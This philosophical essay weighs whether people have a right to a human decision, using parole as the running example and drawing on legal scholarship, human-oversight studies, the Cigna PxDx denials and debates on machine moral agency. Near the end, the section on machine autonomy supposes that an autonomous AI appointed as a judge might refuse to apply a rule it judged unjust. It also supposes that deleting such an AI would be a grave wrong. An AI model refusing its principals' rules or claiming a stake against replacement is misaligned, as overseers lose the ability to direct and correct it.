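### Huq and Tasioulas on the right itself

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible justifications for such a right: that people decide more accurately than machines, that those affected need to take part and receive reasons, that the state owes each person a reasoned and individual judgment, and that automation harms society more widely. He finds that none of them supports a general right.

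On the first, Huq replies that accuracy varies with the task and that machines are often more accurate. Participation and reasons matter, but human officials frequently decide from documents alone and give reasons that do not reflect how they reached the result. A legislature can also require a machine process to accept evidence and allow appeals. Humans, too, generalise when they judge individuals, as Chiao's bail example showed. Huq would usually prefer an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so about 40 of every 100 people it gives a 40 per cent chance of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's right would also let people challenge a system over due process, privacy or discrimination.

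Huq's argument is a strong answer to laws based on concern about error. If Louisiana's prisoners could choose between a board that ignores its own biases and a tested system they could challenge in court, many would sensibly choose the system. Huq's right would also let people challenge the tool's design, and one successful challenge could help thousands of people, while a reviewer helps one applicant at a time.

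Tasioulas can accept everything Huq says about accuracy and still think it matters who is judging, because his humanistic ethics values procedures and participation as well as results. The reciprocity he values, which no calibration standard measures, is possible because a human judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could one day be in the defendant's position.

Huq could reply that few people meet their judges as equals. The theft laws that bind a poor defendant may bind the wealthy judge who sentences him only in a formal sense. The value Tasioulas describes seems real in a jury trial, where ordinary citizens take turns judging one another, but weak in a credit office. Other values can also outweigh it, such as a much shorter wait or fewer innocent people in prison. It is therefore a poor basis for a right with no exceptions, though still a good reason to keep people in charge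 of criminal judgment, where the state condemns someone in the name of his fellow citizens.

Huq and Tasioulas would also offer different remedies to the prisoner who receives a correct refusal by letter. Huq would give him the means to test the system, and if it passed, he would have no further complaint. Tasioulas has reason to want a person to judge him from the start, because someone who only checks a finished decision has not judged him. European law mostly offers him human review of the decision if he asks for it.

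## Does a human in the process give people what the arguments promise?

The law usually tries to remedy automated decisions by putting a person somewhere in the process. But the reviewer may have stopped exercising their own judgment, and even a conscientious reviewer may not show the prisoner anything he would recognise as respect. Researchers have studied how reviewers respond to a machine's advice, and have asked people how it feels when a person, a machine or both decide about them.

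### What oversight policies ask of reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of these seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information herself.

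Green found little evidence that people can reliably catch a system's mistakes. Judges and social workers can already overrule their systems, but people tend to do so at the wrong times. Explanations often make people trust an output more, even when it is wrong, and training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. The task is hard mainly because an agency buys a system for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes.

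Green's best example of muddled thinking about oversight is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, there is no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence. If it can change one, a reminder to use discretion is a weak safeguard.

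Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they improve outcomes, whereas Susienka wants an official who makes the judgment his own. An official could do that and still make the results slightly worse. Green's evidence therefore weakens the case for oversight as a safety measure, but it weakens the case for oversight as a form of respect only where it shows that reviewers have stopped judging.

### Do reviewers defer?

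Doctors often follow an AI system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 45 per cent.

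Warnings don't seem to prevent this. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a small trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all been trained to question AI output. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal advice on six cases, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic scores were 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. The doctors were still thinking, since they would presumably have scored much worse if they had copied every error, but they accepted errors often enough to hurt patients.

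Judges are less inclined to follow AI advice. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on criminal risk assessment and describe the effect of AI aids on bail and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues arranged for a judge to see a risk report in a random half of 1,891 cases, and the report made little difference to the decisions. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges kept their authority over the decisions, but it is hard to see how that helped the defendants.

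Albright, an economist, found a case where judges did respond to advice. Kentucky changed how it attached recommendations to risk predictions, but judges went on seeing the same predictions. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent, although the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright argues that a recommendation gives a judge "cover", because a visible mistake does her less harm if she was following official advice.

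A judge's reasons for following a recommendation matter more here than how often she follows one. She takes responsibility for the decision if she agrees with the recommendation after thinking about the defendant. She avoids that responsibility if she follows it so that nobody will blame her, even if the man she releases ought to be free. The court's records would not show which of these reasons she had.

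Honest reviewers would agree with a very accurate system nearly every time, which is a problem for regulators who treat frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding. It would be better to have the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the output. Green mentions some experiments in which this improved the joint decision. It also ensures that at least one person has formed a judgment about the prisoner, though it uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

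### Signing refusals in bulk

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum jointly reported an extreme case in March 2023. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare each claim with a list of the tests it accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match, the system sends it to a company doctor, who signs the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said that fifty claims took ten seconds.

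One of the refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had taken a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found the deficiency, but Cigna told him in a letter signed by one of its medical directors that the test had not been medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test.

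A right to human review after a decision does little for people who never ask for it. Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Patients in its Medicare Advantage plans, which use a different process for approving treatment in advance, appealed about one refusal in five, and ProPublica reports that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit by patients, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up approvals, and its doctors consider the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they agree to a refusal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Either way, PxDx is a much simpler tool than a modern AI model.

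The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors were the ones using the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025. He wrote that the plan's plain language did not support the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He was ruling only on which parts of the case could proceed, and he dismissed some of them. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients have since asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

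Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, maintains that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Suppose he is right about all of them, and the patients are right about how the doctors signed. The patients still have a complaint that doesn't depend on any contested idea about recognition, because the company promised them a doctor's judgment and then sent refusals signed by doctors when no doctor had judged the claims. The company's conduct resembles that of Kant's lying borrower. A letter saying that software had refused the claim would have been less insulting, so involving a person who only signs can be worse than involving no one.

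### The person who takes the blame

Nominal review can also harm the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She found that people often blame a human operator who had little control over the machine's actions. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

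The Uber crash in Tempe shows how this can work in law. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, but the company had suppressed the emergency braking and asked one person to watch a machine that usually needed no intervention.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and disciplined the officers, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have been more careful, but the chief and the vendors had given them an unreliable tool.

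Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls people in this position "totemic humans". They are a problem for the view that respect requires only that somebody can be held responsible, since a scapegoat meets that requirement. A Kantian can add that an institution which employs a reviewer mainly to absorb blame is using her merely as a means, so a badly designed safeguard may wrong the reviewer as well as the person subject to the decision.

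Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would review the proposal before the agency could use the system. This puts responsibility on the people with the power, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has thought about a particular prisoner.

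### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say more exactly what control requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper mostly about weapons and self-driving cars. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from this:

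- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. She must understand what it can do, and appreciate that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each output, so a car that brakes by itself could satisfy both with nobody at the controls. A doctor's approval does not satisfy the tracing condition if she signs a list of refusals without knowing what is on it.

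Whether the TIGER score in Louisiana's parole rule tracks the relevant reasons depends on whose reasons count. If parole exists to release people who have changed, the score fails because it leaves out what a prisoner has done in prison. It may do quite well if parole exists to keep statistically risky people locked up. Tracing is also doubtful, because the legislators who made the score decisive may not have understood it. The researchers who built it did, but they didn't make that decision.

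The conditions require more than liability. A company can be liable for a system that none of its staff understands, and Elish's operators can take the blame for things they did not control, but neither arrangement would meet the conditions. Now suppose an informed and conscientious legislator writes a parole limit, understands the program that applies it, and is ready to defend both. She could meet the conditions for every letter the program sends without knowing that the prisoner in our example exists.

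Tracking and tracing therefore ensure that someone can answer for the system. A Kantian who favours rules may need nothing more, but Susienka wants someone to answer for the decision to refuse this particular man. We could also require the person to whom we trace the decision to have considered the individual it affects, but that would restate Susienka's premise, which a theory of control can't prove.

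### How people rate human and machine decisions

People who read about automated decisions usually dislike them, though for varied reasons. In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Paul Formosa and colleagues asked participants to read about a healthcare decision and say whether it treated the patient with dignity and respect. The researchers varied the decision-maker (human or AI), the outcome for the patient (good or bad) and the type of decision (diagnosis or allocation of scarce resources). Participants preferred human decision-makers and thought that AI was dehumanising, but they also felt better treated when the outcome was good. The decision-maker affected their sense of respectful treatment more than the outcome did in diagnosis, but less than the outcome did in allocation.

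A philosopher might have expected the reverse, because allocating a scarce treatment means weighing one person's claim against another's, and that looks like a judgment someone should answer for. Parole is closer to allocation than to diagnosis, so the result gives some support to the view that a prisoner who wants to go home cares more about being refused than about how the board refuses him.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) came closer to our parole example. Its American participants read about John Smith, who always loses his case. He is refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

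Participants thought human judges were fairer than algorithms. But they rated both as fairer when John got a hearing, even though the algorithm's version consisted of talking to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm that gave John a hearing could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. This suggests that many people would think an official who refuses parole based on the file alone is no fairer than a machine that interviews the prisoner.

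An exploratory analysis of participants' reasons was less favourable to the traditions. Participants rated the algorithm lower more because they doubted its accuracy and thoroughness than because they thought John had lacked a voice or that the judge had not understood him. If that is right, better engineering could remove much of the public's objection, and less of it comes from what Susienka and Noddings consider most important.

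### When a token reviewer is enough

Three members of that team and two colleagues later tested the arrangement that the law prefers. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the human reviewer removed the fairness gap overall, even when the reviewer gave the case minimal scrutiny.

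*Fair governance with humans and machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), an earlier study of policing, school admissions and refugee placement, found that people preferred humans to decide with an algorithm's help and to stay highly involved. The newer result suggests that a brief glance by a human may be enough to satisfy them. If so, an agency that wanted only public acceptance would have no reason to pay for careful review. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight makes a bad process look legitimate.

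This finding is awkward for both sides of the debate. Supporters of human authority can say that people value it so much that even a little reassures them. But the participants could not tell, or did not mind, that they were getting very little. They could at least read in the vignettes how brief the review was, while Van Terheyden had only a signature.

### Identical messages and different labels

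Care ethicists might expect the gap to be wider where people want sympathy instead of a verdict. Matan Rubin and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described their own emotional situations and received supportive replies. An AI model had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI rated the replies lower.

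The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, which fits Noddings's view that the carer's attitude matters more than what she does. Since the label made a difference, people apparently wanted more than well-chosen words and cared whether a statement like "I feel for you" was true.

But the participants who believed a human had written to them felt supported, even though no human had. For Noddings, the response of the person cared for completes the caring, but here no one was caring for the participants.

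### Thinking about God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright, reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider recommendations from AI and relied less on human recommenders, in choices ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. If Christians are right that God gave human beings charge of one another, one might have expected reminders of God to make people warier of handing decisions to AI. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that human beings are fallible. They also report supporting data on the use of automated financial advisers from more than 53,000 people in 21 countries, though a pattern across countries could have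 many causes.

Psychologists have had trouble repeating some earlier findings about religious reminders. When Charlotte Gomes and Michael McCullough reran a well-known experiment with a larger sample in 2015, they found that unobtrusive religious words did not make people more generous with money. Their result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect Karataş and Cutright found, but it doesn't refute them, because the experiment measured a different outcome and used a subtler method.

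Even if the effect is solid, it has little bearing on the doctrine, because taking a program's advice about a film or a filling is different from letting it judge another person. The explanation is more interesting than the result, because humility about human judgment is also a Christian theme. A believer who takes that theme seriously may conclude that a parole board should get all the help it can, and still think that its members must account for how they use it.

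### Feeling respected and being respected

Governments can use surveys to find out whether people will accept a process, which matters because people are more willing to obey laws that seem fair to them. Surveys can also correct claims about experience. The claim that nobody could feel heard by a machine is a prediction, and the robot court experiments are evidence against it. But most participants were imagining a stranger's case or a hypothetical one of their own, and none were sent to prison as a result.

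Being respected is different from feeling respected. A board member may privately despise a prisoner but smile at him throughout the hearing, and the prisoner may go back to his cell content. Another prisoner may feel insulted by a judge who considered his case with great care. If recognition respect is an attitude that somebody must have, as Susienka thinks, no survey of the people judged can establish whether it was present.

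Public opinion matters more to the version of the dignity argument that says an automated refusal is insulting mainly because people take it as a sign that the state couldn't be bothered with them. If so, the insult depends on convention, as it does when someone keeps his hat on in court, and it may disappear once everyone is used to automated refusals. Someone who thinks these refusals would be wrong even in a society that accepted them can't cite today's surveys as support.

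People may come to trust algorithms with good records as they grow familiar with them, but familiarity could also reduce trust. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

Distrust of officials also matters. In the 2026 experiments, the human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely for white and for conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals, possibly because a human reviewer is less reassuring to people who expect officials to treat them badly. In 2021, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser reported a similar result from a survey experiment in which Black Americans viewed traffic cameras more favourably, compared with police officers, if the police force had few Black members. A Black prisoner who would rather have a machine decide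 his case than the local parole board may agree with Susienka's account of recognition but doubt that this board would give him that recognition.

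## What if the machine decides better, or can reason morally?

A prisoner may want a machine to decide his case because it makes fewer mistakes. The parole example has so far left out this reason, because in it the board and the machine reach the same correct verdict. In practice they would often disagree, and if the machine makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a human decision would lead to more wrong verdicts.

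### The cost of refusing

In a hypothetical state, parole boards make 10,000 decisions a year and get 20 per cent of them wrong, either by keeping a harmless man in prison or by releasing someone who goes on to hurt people. An AI system would get 12 per cent wrong. If the state keeps its boards, it misjudges 2,000 prisoners a year instead of 1,200, a difference of 800 people.

Those 800 are a net figure, because the system would also make some mistakes that the boards avoid. Suppose the boards and the system would both misjudge the same 600 people. Switching to the system would then correct 1,400 wrong decisions but introduce 600 new ones. Each prisoner the system newly misjudges has a real grievance, but so does each of the 1,400 if the state keeps its boards.

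The state could also let the boards decide with the system's advice, as Asaro suggests for soldiers. If advised boards got 15 per cent wrong, keeping the decision with humans would result in 300 extra misjudgments instead of 800. But Green's evidence suggests that people often overrule advice when they should follow it, so the state would have to measure the improvement before relying on it.

It is difficult to measure whether a machine decides better, because a man who stays in prison can't show that he would have kept out of trouble. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Some judges there released many more defendants than others, so the researchers could see how defendants released by lenient judges behaved when stricter judges would have jailed them. They estimated that using an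 algorithm could cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by about 40 per cent without increasing crime. These estimates came from a simulation, and no judge used the algorithm.

### Judges and language models

Newer studies test language models, which can read a file and write a judgment as well as produce a score. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had tested on 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had slightly swayed the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in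 which Posner described a further experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, but the AI models made none.

Posner does not conclude that models should replace judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether his audience would want them on the bench. But human flexibility includes responding to things that should not matter. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites the claim that parole boards grow harsher until they eat, along with a paper that disputes it. In *Generative Gap Filling*'s own tests, people disagreed with one another about legal questions far more than AI models did.

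Answers can agree and still be wrong, though. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that leading models of the time could change their answers when asked the same question again. The models also agreed with one another more than with the courts' decisions, perhaps because they had been trained on similar texts. If every court used similar models, a prisoner's appeal might repeat the original mistake.

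*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4 per cent for legal knowledge when it could look up documents, but the models did badly at writing judgments. One examiner commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Today's models are considerably more capable, so these failures don't support a lasting case against AI judges. None of this research shows that a system would make better decisions than a parole board, but it would be rash to assume that one never will.

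### How much accuracy each tradition would give up

If delegating decisions to AI violated dignity in Kant's strict sense, no number of corrected mistakes could justify it. Heyns takes roughly this view of delegating decisions to kill. Susienka treats the human decision as an important good that other considerations can outweigh, since she allows exceptions when AI is the best option overall.

A Kantian can also argue for the system without adding up benefits to different people. Before anyone knows whom it will misjudge, every applicant can see that his own risk of a wrong decision would fall from 20 to 12 per cent. He therefore has a reason to accept the change for his own sake, much as the German commission thought everyone could accept cars programmed to reduce injuries. The argument works only if everyone's risk falls. If the risk rose to 25 per cent for prisoners from one city, they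 would have no such reason to accept the system, even if the average risk fell.

Noddings would refuse to specify how much attention should be given up for a gain in accuracy. But anyone who cares for a prisoner will badly want to keep him from spending three extra years in prison by mistake, and Tronto counts competence as part of care. On this approach, attention is one good among others, and a parole board member who uses an accurate system may be caring better than one who relies on her impressions.

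Christian answers depend on what is at stake. Leo XIV forbids machines to make lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions, and he makes no exception for machines that make fewer mistakes. For other decisions, stewardship can support arguments both for and against letting the machine decide. The 800 people bear God's image too, so a board that declines the more accurate system owes them an explanation.

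Restorative traditions have the least reason to resist a machine that decides better, because fewer wrong decisions would mean less harm to repair. The state could still arrange a meeting for any of the 1,200 people who wanted one. This arrangement is compatible with Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

### Letting the prisoner choose

The state could let the prisoner choose, and there is some evidence about what people choose when the result matters to them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, and more of them started the job and stayed in it. The people hired were no less productive.

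According to an earlier summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 78 per cent of applicants with a choice picked the AI, and those with low test scores were more likely to do so. Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* that many candidates, especially women, felt less judged by the AI. Susienka holds that automation wrongs people by denying them a human judge. Some of these applicants evidently found it a relief not to face one in the interview, although a human still decided their applications.

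Letting people choose who or what assesses them can hurt some of them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built on data from the same experiment, in which employers treat an applicant's choice of interviewer as information about the applicant. Weaker applicants then do worse than they would under random assignment, even when everybody understands how the choice will be read. A parole board might likewise suspect that a prisoner who turned down an accurate system expected a bad score.

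The prisoner's choice also doesn't protect anyone else. A dangerous prisoner who interviews well has good reason to choose the board, and the people he might harm after release have no say. Letting people choose is easier to defend when a mistake would mostly harm the person choosing, as with many medical treatments.

### Acting for the right reasons

Some critics think that even a perfectly accurate machine would be unfit to decide, because it cannot make moral judgments. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this about weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), sets out their first argument in three steps:

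1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules.
2. Nobody can do this.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second step draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that applying a moral code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however subtle the code is. Danaher doubted the first step, because a machine might infer its own principles from examples. His doubt now looks well founded, because language models learn largely from examples and can discuss moral problems that no programmer foresaw.

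GPT-4o complicates this reply a little. Nobody had given it a complete rulebook, yet in the war crimes case it applied precedent in something like the rigid way that worried McDowell. We can't infer how a system judges from how engineers built it, so we have to test it.

In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) tested three chatbots on questions about dignity and well-being. All three recognised a possible affront when asked whether a policeman had violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off a pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. But they nearly always missed a threat to human values when the question didn't mention one. The chatbots dated from 2023 and 2024, and later models may do better. The paper distinguishes moral competence, which is understanding human values, from moral agency, which requires having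 intentions and making moral decisions.

The second argument of Purves and his colleagues concerns agency, so it would still apply however competent machines became. They imagine a soldier who obeys every law of war but fights because he hates the enemy's race. We think something is wrong with sending him. We are also uneasy about a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is not moved by any moral reason. A machine would at best be like the sociopath, because it would do the right thing but not for the right reason.

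They think this objection always counts against the machine, but that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. Danaher gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier, particularly from the point of view of the people near his targets.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons. A machine that cannot act for a wrong reason may therefore be preferable to a soldier who might. Similarly, an AI parole system cannot enjoy humiliating a prisoner, although one trained on the decisions of contemptuous officials might treat him as they would have. Two of the three original philosophers later wrote, in Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's *Autonomous Weapons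 Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human does the killing.

### Sparrow on ethics as personal

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues more from the nature of ethics than from how machines work. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in poor health. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows it, and sleeps soundly.

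Most of us would think Adam shallow, but not Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, or Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Sparrow, following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, says the difference is that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but if Adam comes to regret the decision, his remorse will be for what he himself did, and it won't help that the app was the best available.

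This part of the argument is persuasive, and it holds even if the app is right. It counts against a board that adopts a system's answer without thinking further. But estimating a prisoner's risk is more like Brian's sum, while deciding whether to take a chance on him is closer to Adam's problem.

Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. A sentence that would be banal on a tea towel can be profound from someone who has sat at a parent's deathbed. Machines have no lives of this kind, and no faces or bodies to show whether they are serious, so they cannot "stand behind" their words. He thinks we could never make sense of a machine feeling remorse for the same reason.

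This explains why we take some problems to a wise friend, but it explains less about judges. A prisoner usually knows nothing about the lives of his board members, whose authority comes from their appointment. The requirement of an expressive body also seems too strong. A paralysed woman who can communicate only by typing could show remorse through what she writes and how she treats people over the following years. A chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations couldn't do that, but an AI agent with a lasting memory could at least change its conduct because of an earlier wrong.

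### Good advice and answerability

People often rate AI moral advice highly. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to assess moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by humans on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

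These results count against the view that a machine's moral advice will sound empty. They don't refute Sparrow, who already accepts that a machine can offer the kind of guidance found in a book. People can also rate bad advice highly. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about sacrificing one person to save five, and that the advice influenced people more than they realised.

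Giving good reasons is different from answering for a decision. Suppose the woman with the false benefits debt asks why the agency thought she had cheated. A model could write her a clear explanation, but it could also write an equally clear one for the opposite conclusion. To answer her properly, a decision-maker has to give the reasons it acted on, be ready to change its mind if they turn out to be bad, and accept the consequences.

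Posner doubts that AI systems meet the first condition, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the result. He says something similar about judges, whose published opinions do not always reveal their motives. The second condition looks easier to meet, since engineers can let a system reconsider a case and reverse its decision. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should be able to respond appropriately to blame, because they will make mistakes and need to improve.

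Governments might make AI agents legally liable for the harm they cause. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign as needed. Maritime law, for instance, lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owner may be out of reach. A court could similarly seize the funds of an AI agent that had outlived its owner. But a ship doesn't accept responsibility for a collision. The arrangement gives the victim something to sue, but she may still want someone to say that the decision was theirs.

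### If a machine had autonomy

Kant grounds dignity in autonomy, so his argument does not rule out moral machines simply because they are not human. As a young man he speculated about rational inhabitants of other planets. An AI that truly had autonomy would have dignity. It could recognise a prisoner as a fellow lawgiver, so a Kantian would have no objection in principle to its judging him.

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) argue against this conclusion, using an argument from Korsgaard. A loan applicant who demands fair treatment from a bank employee must accept that the employee could demand the same if they changed places. Brand and Nannini argue that AI can never take part in this exchange, however well it imitates human reasoning, because it lacks our vulnerability and is not a human being.

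Their argument works for a program that only processes loans. But Korsgaard's point is about sharing reasons, and Kant does not also require those who share them to be human. The idea of a program changing places with a loan applicant is also less far-fetched than it was. Leibo and colleagues discuss an agent that earns money to pay its own server costs, which might well need a loan.

A machine without autonomy cannot give the prisoner the recognition that Susienka requires, but the state may not treat a machine with autonomy merely as equipment. It would be a grave wrong to buy such a being, make it judge 10,000 prisoners a year without its agreement and delete it when a cheaper version appeared. The state would have to appoint it, as it appoints a judge, and accept that it might refuse. If told to apply Louisiana's rule to Calvin Alexander, it might object that the rule was unjust.

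No one knows how to tell whether a machine has this kind of autonomy. A system can write about duty because its training data contains a lot of writing about duty. Kant thought we cannot observe freedom even in ourselves but must assume it when we act.

Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, argues that no discovery will settle whether AI should count as a moral agent or be owed moral concern, because societies design both their machines and their ethics. Leibo and colleagues also treat personhood as something a community confers. This view helps settle who can sign a contract, but it faces a strong Kantian objection. Slave-owning societies denied personhood to the people they enslaved, and those people were wronged even before the law changed. If a machine had autonomy, voting to deny it personhood would be the same sort of mistake.

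### Care, the image of God and repair

To a care ethicist, a machine that reasoned well would not count as a carer unless it had concerns of its own that it could set aside for the hospital patient. A machine with such concerns might care for him in Noddings's sense, even if it reasoned no better than an ordinary nurse. It would then also have needs, and the hospital would have to consider who was meeting them. A Kantian could accept the authority of a brilliant moral reasoner to which nothing mattered, but it would give the widower no care.

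Christian tradition already holds that some nonhuman beings, the angels, reason and choose between good and evil. Aquinas thought their intellects made them in one respect more like God than we are. Yet Genesis gives charge of the earth to human beings, and Paul tells the Corinthians that they will judge angels. A Christian who reads the image as an office can therefore grant that a machine reasons morally and still deny that God has appointed it to that office. The capacity reading would be harder to defend against such a machine. Leo denies that AI has a conscience, and the part of his argument that rests on capacity would lose its main premise if AI ever had one. On the relational reading, much would depend on whether people and machines could know and love one another.

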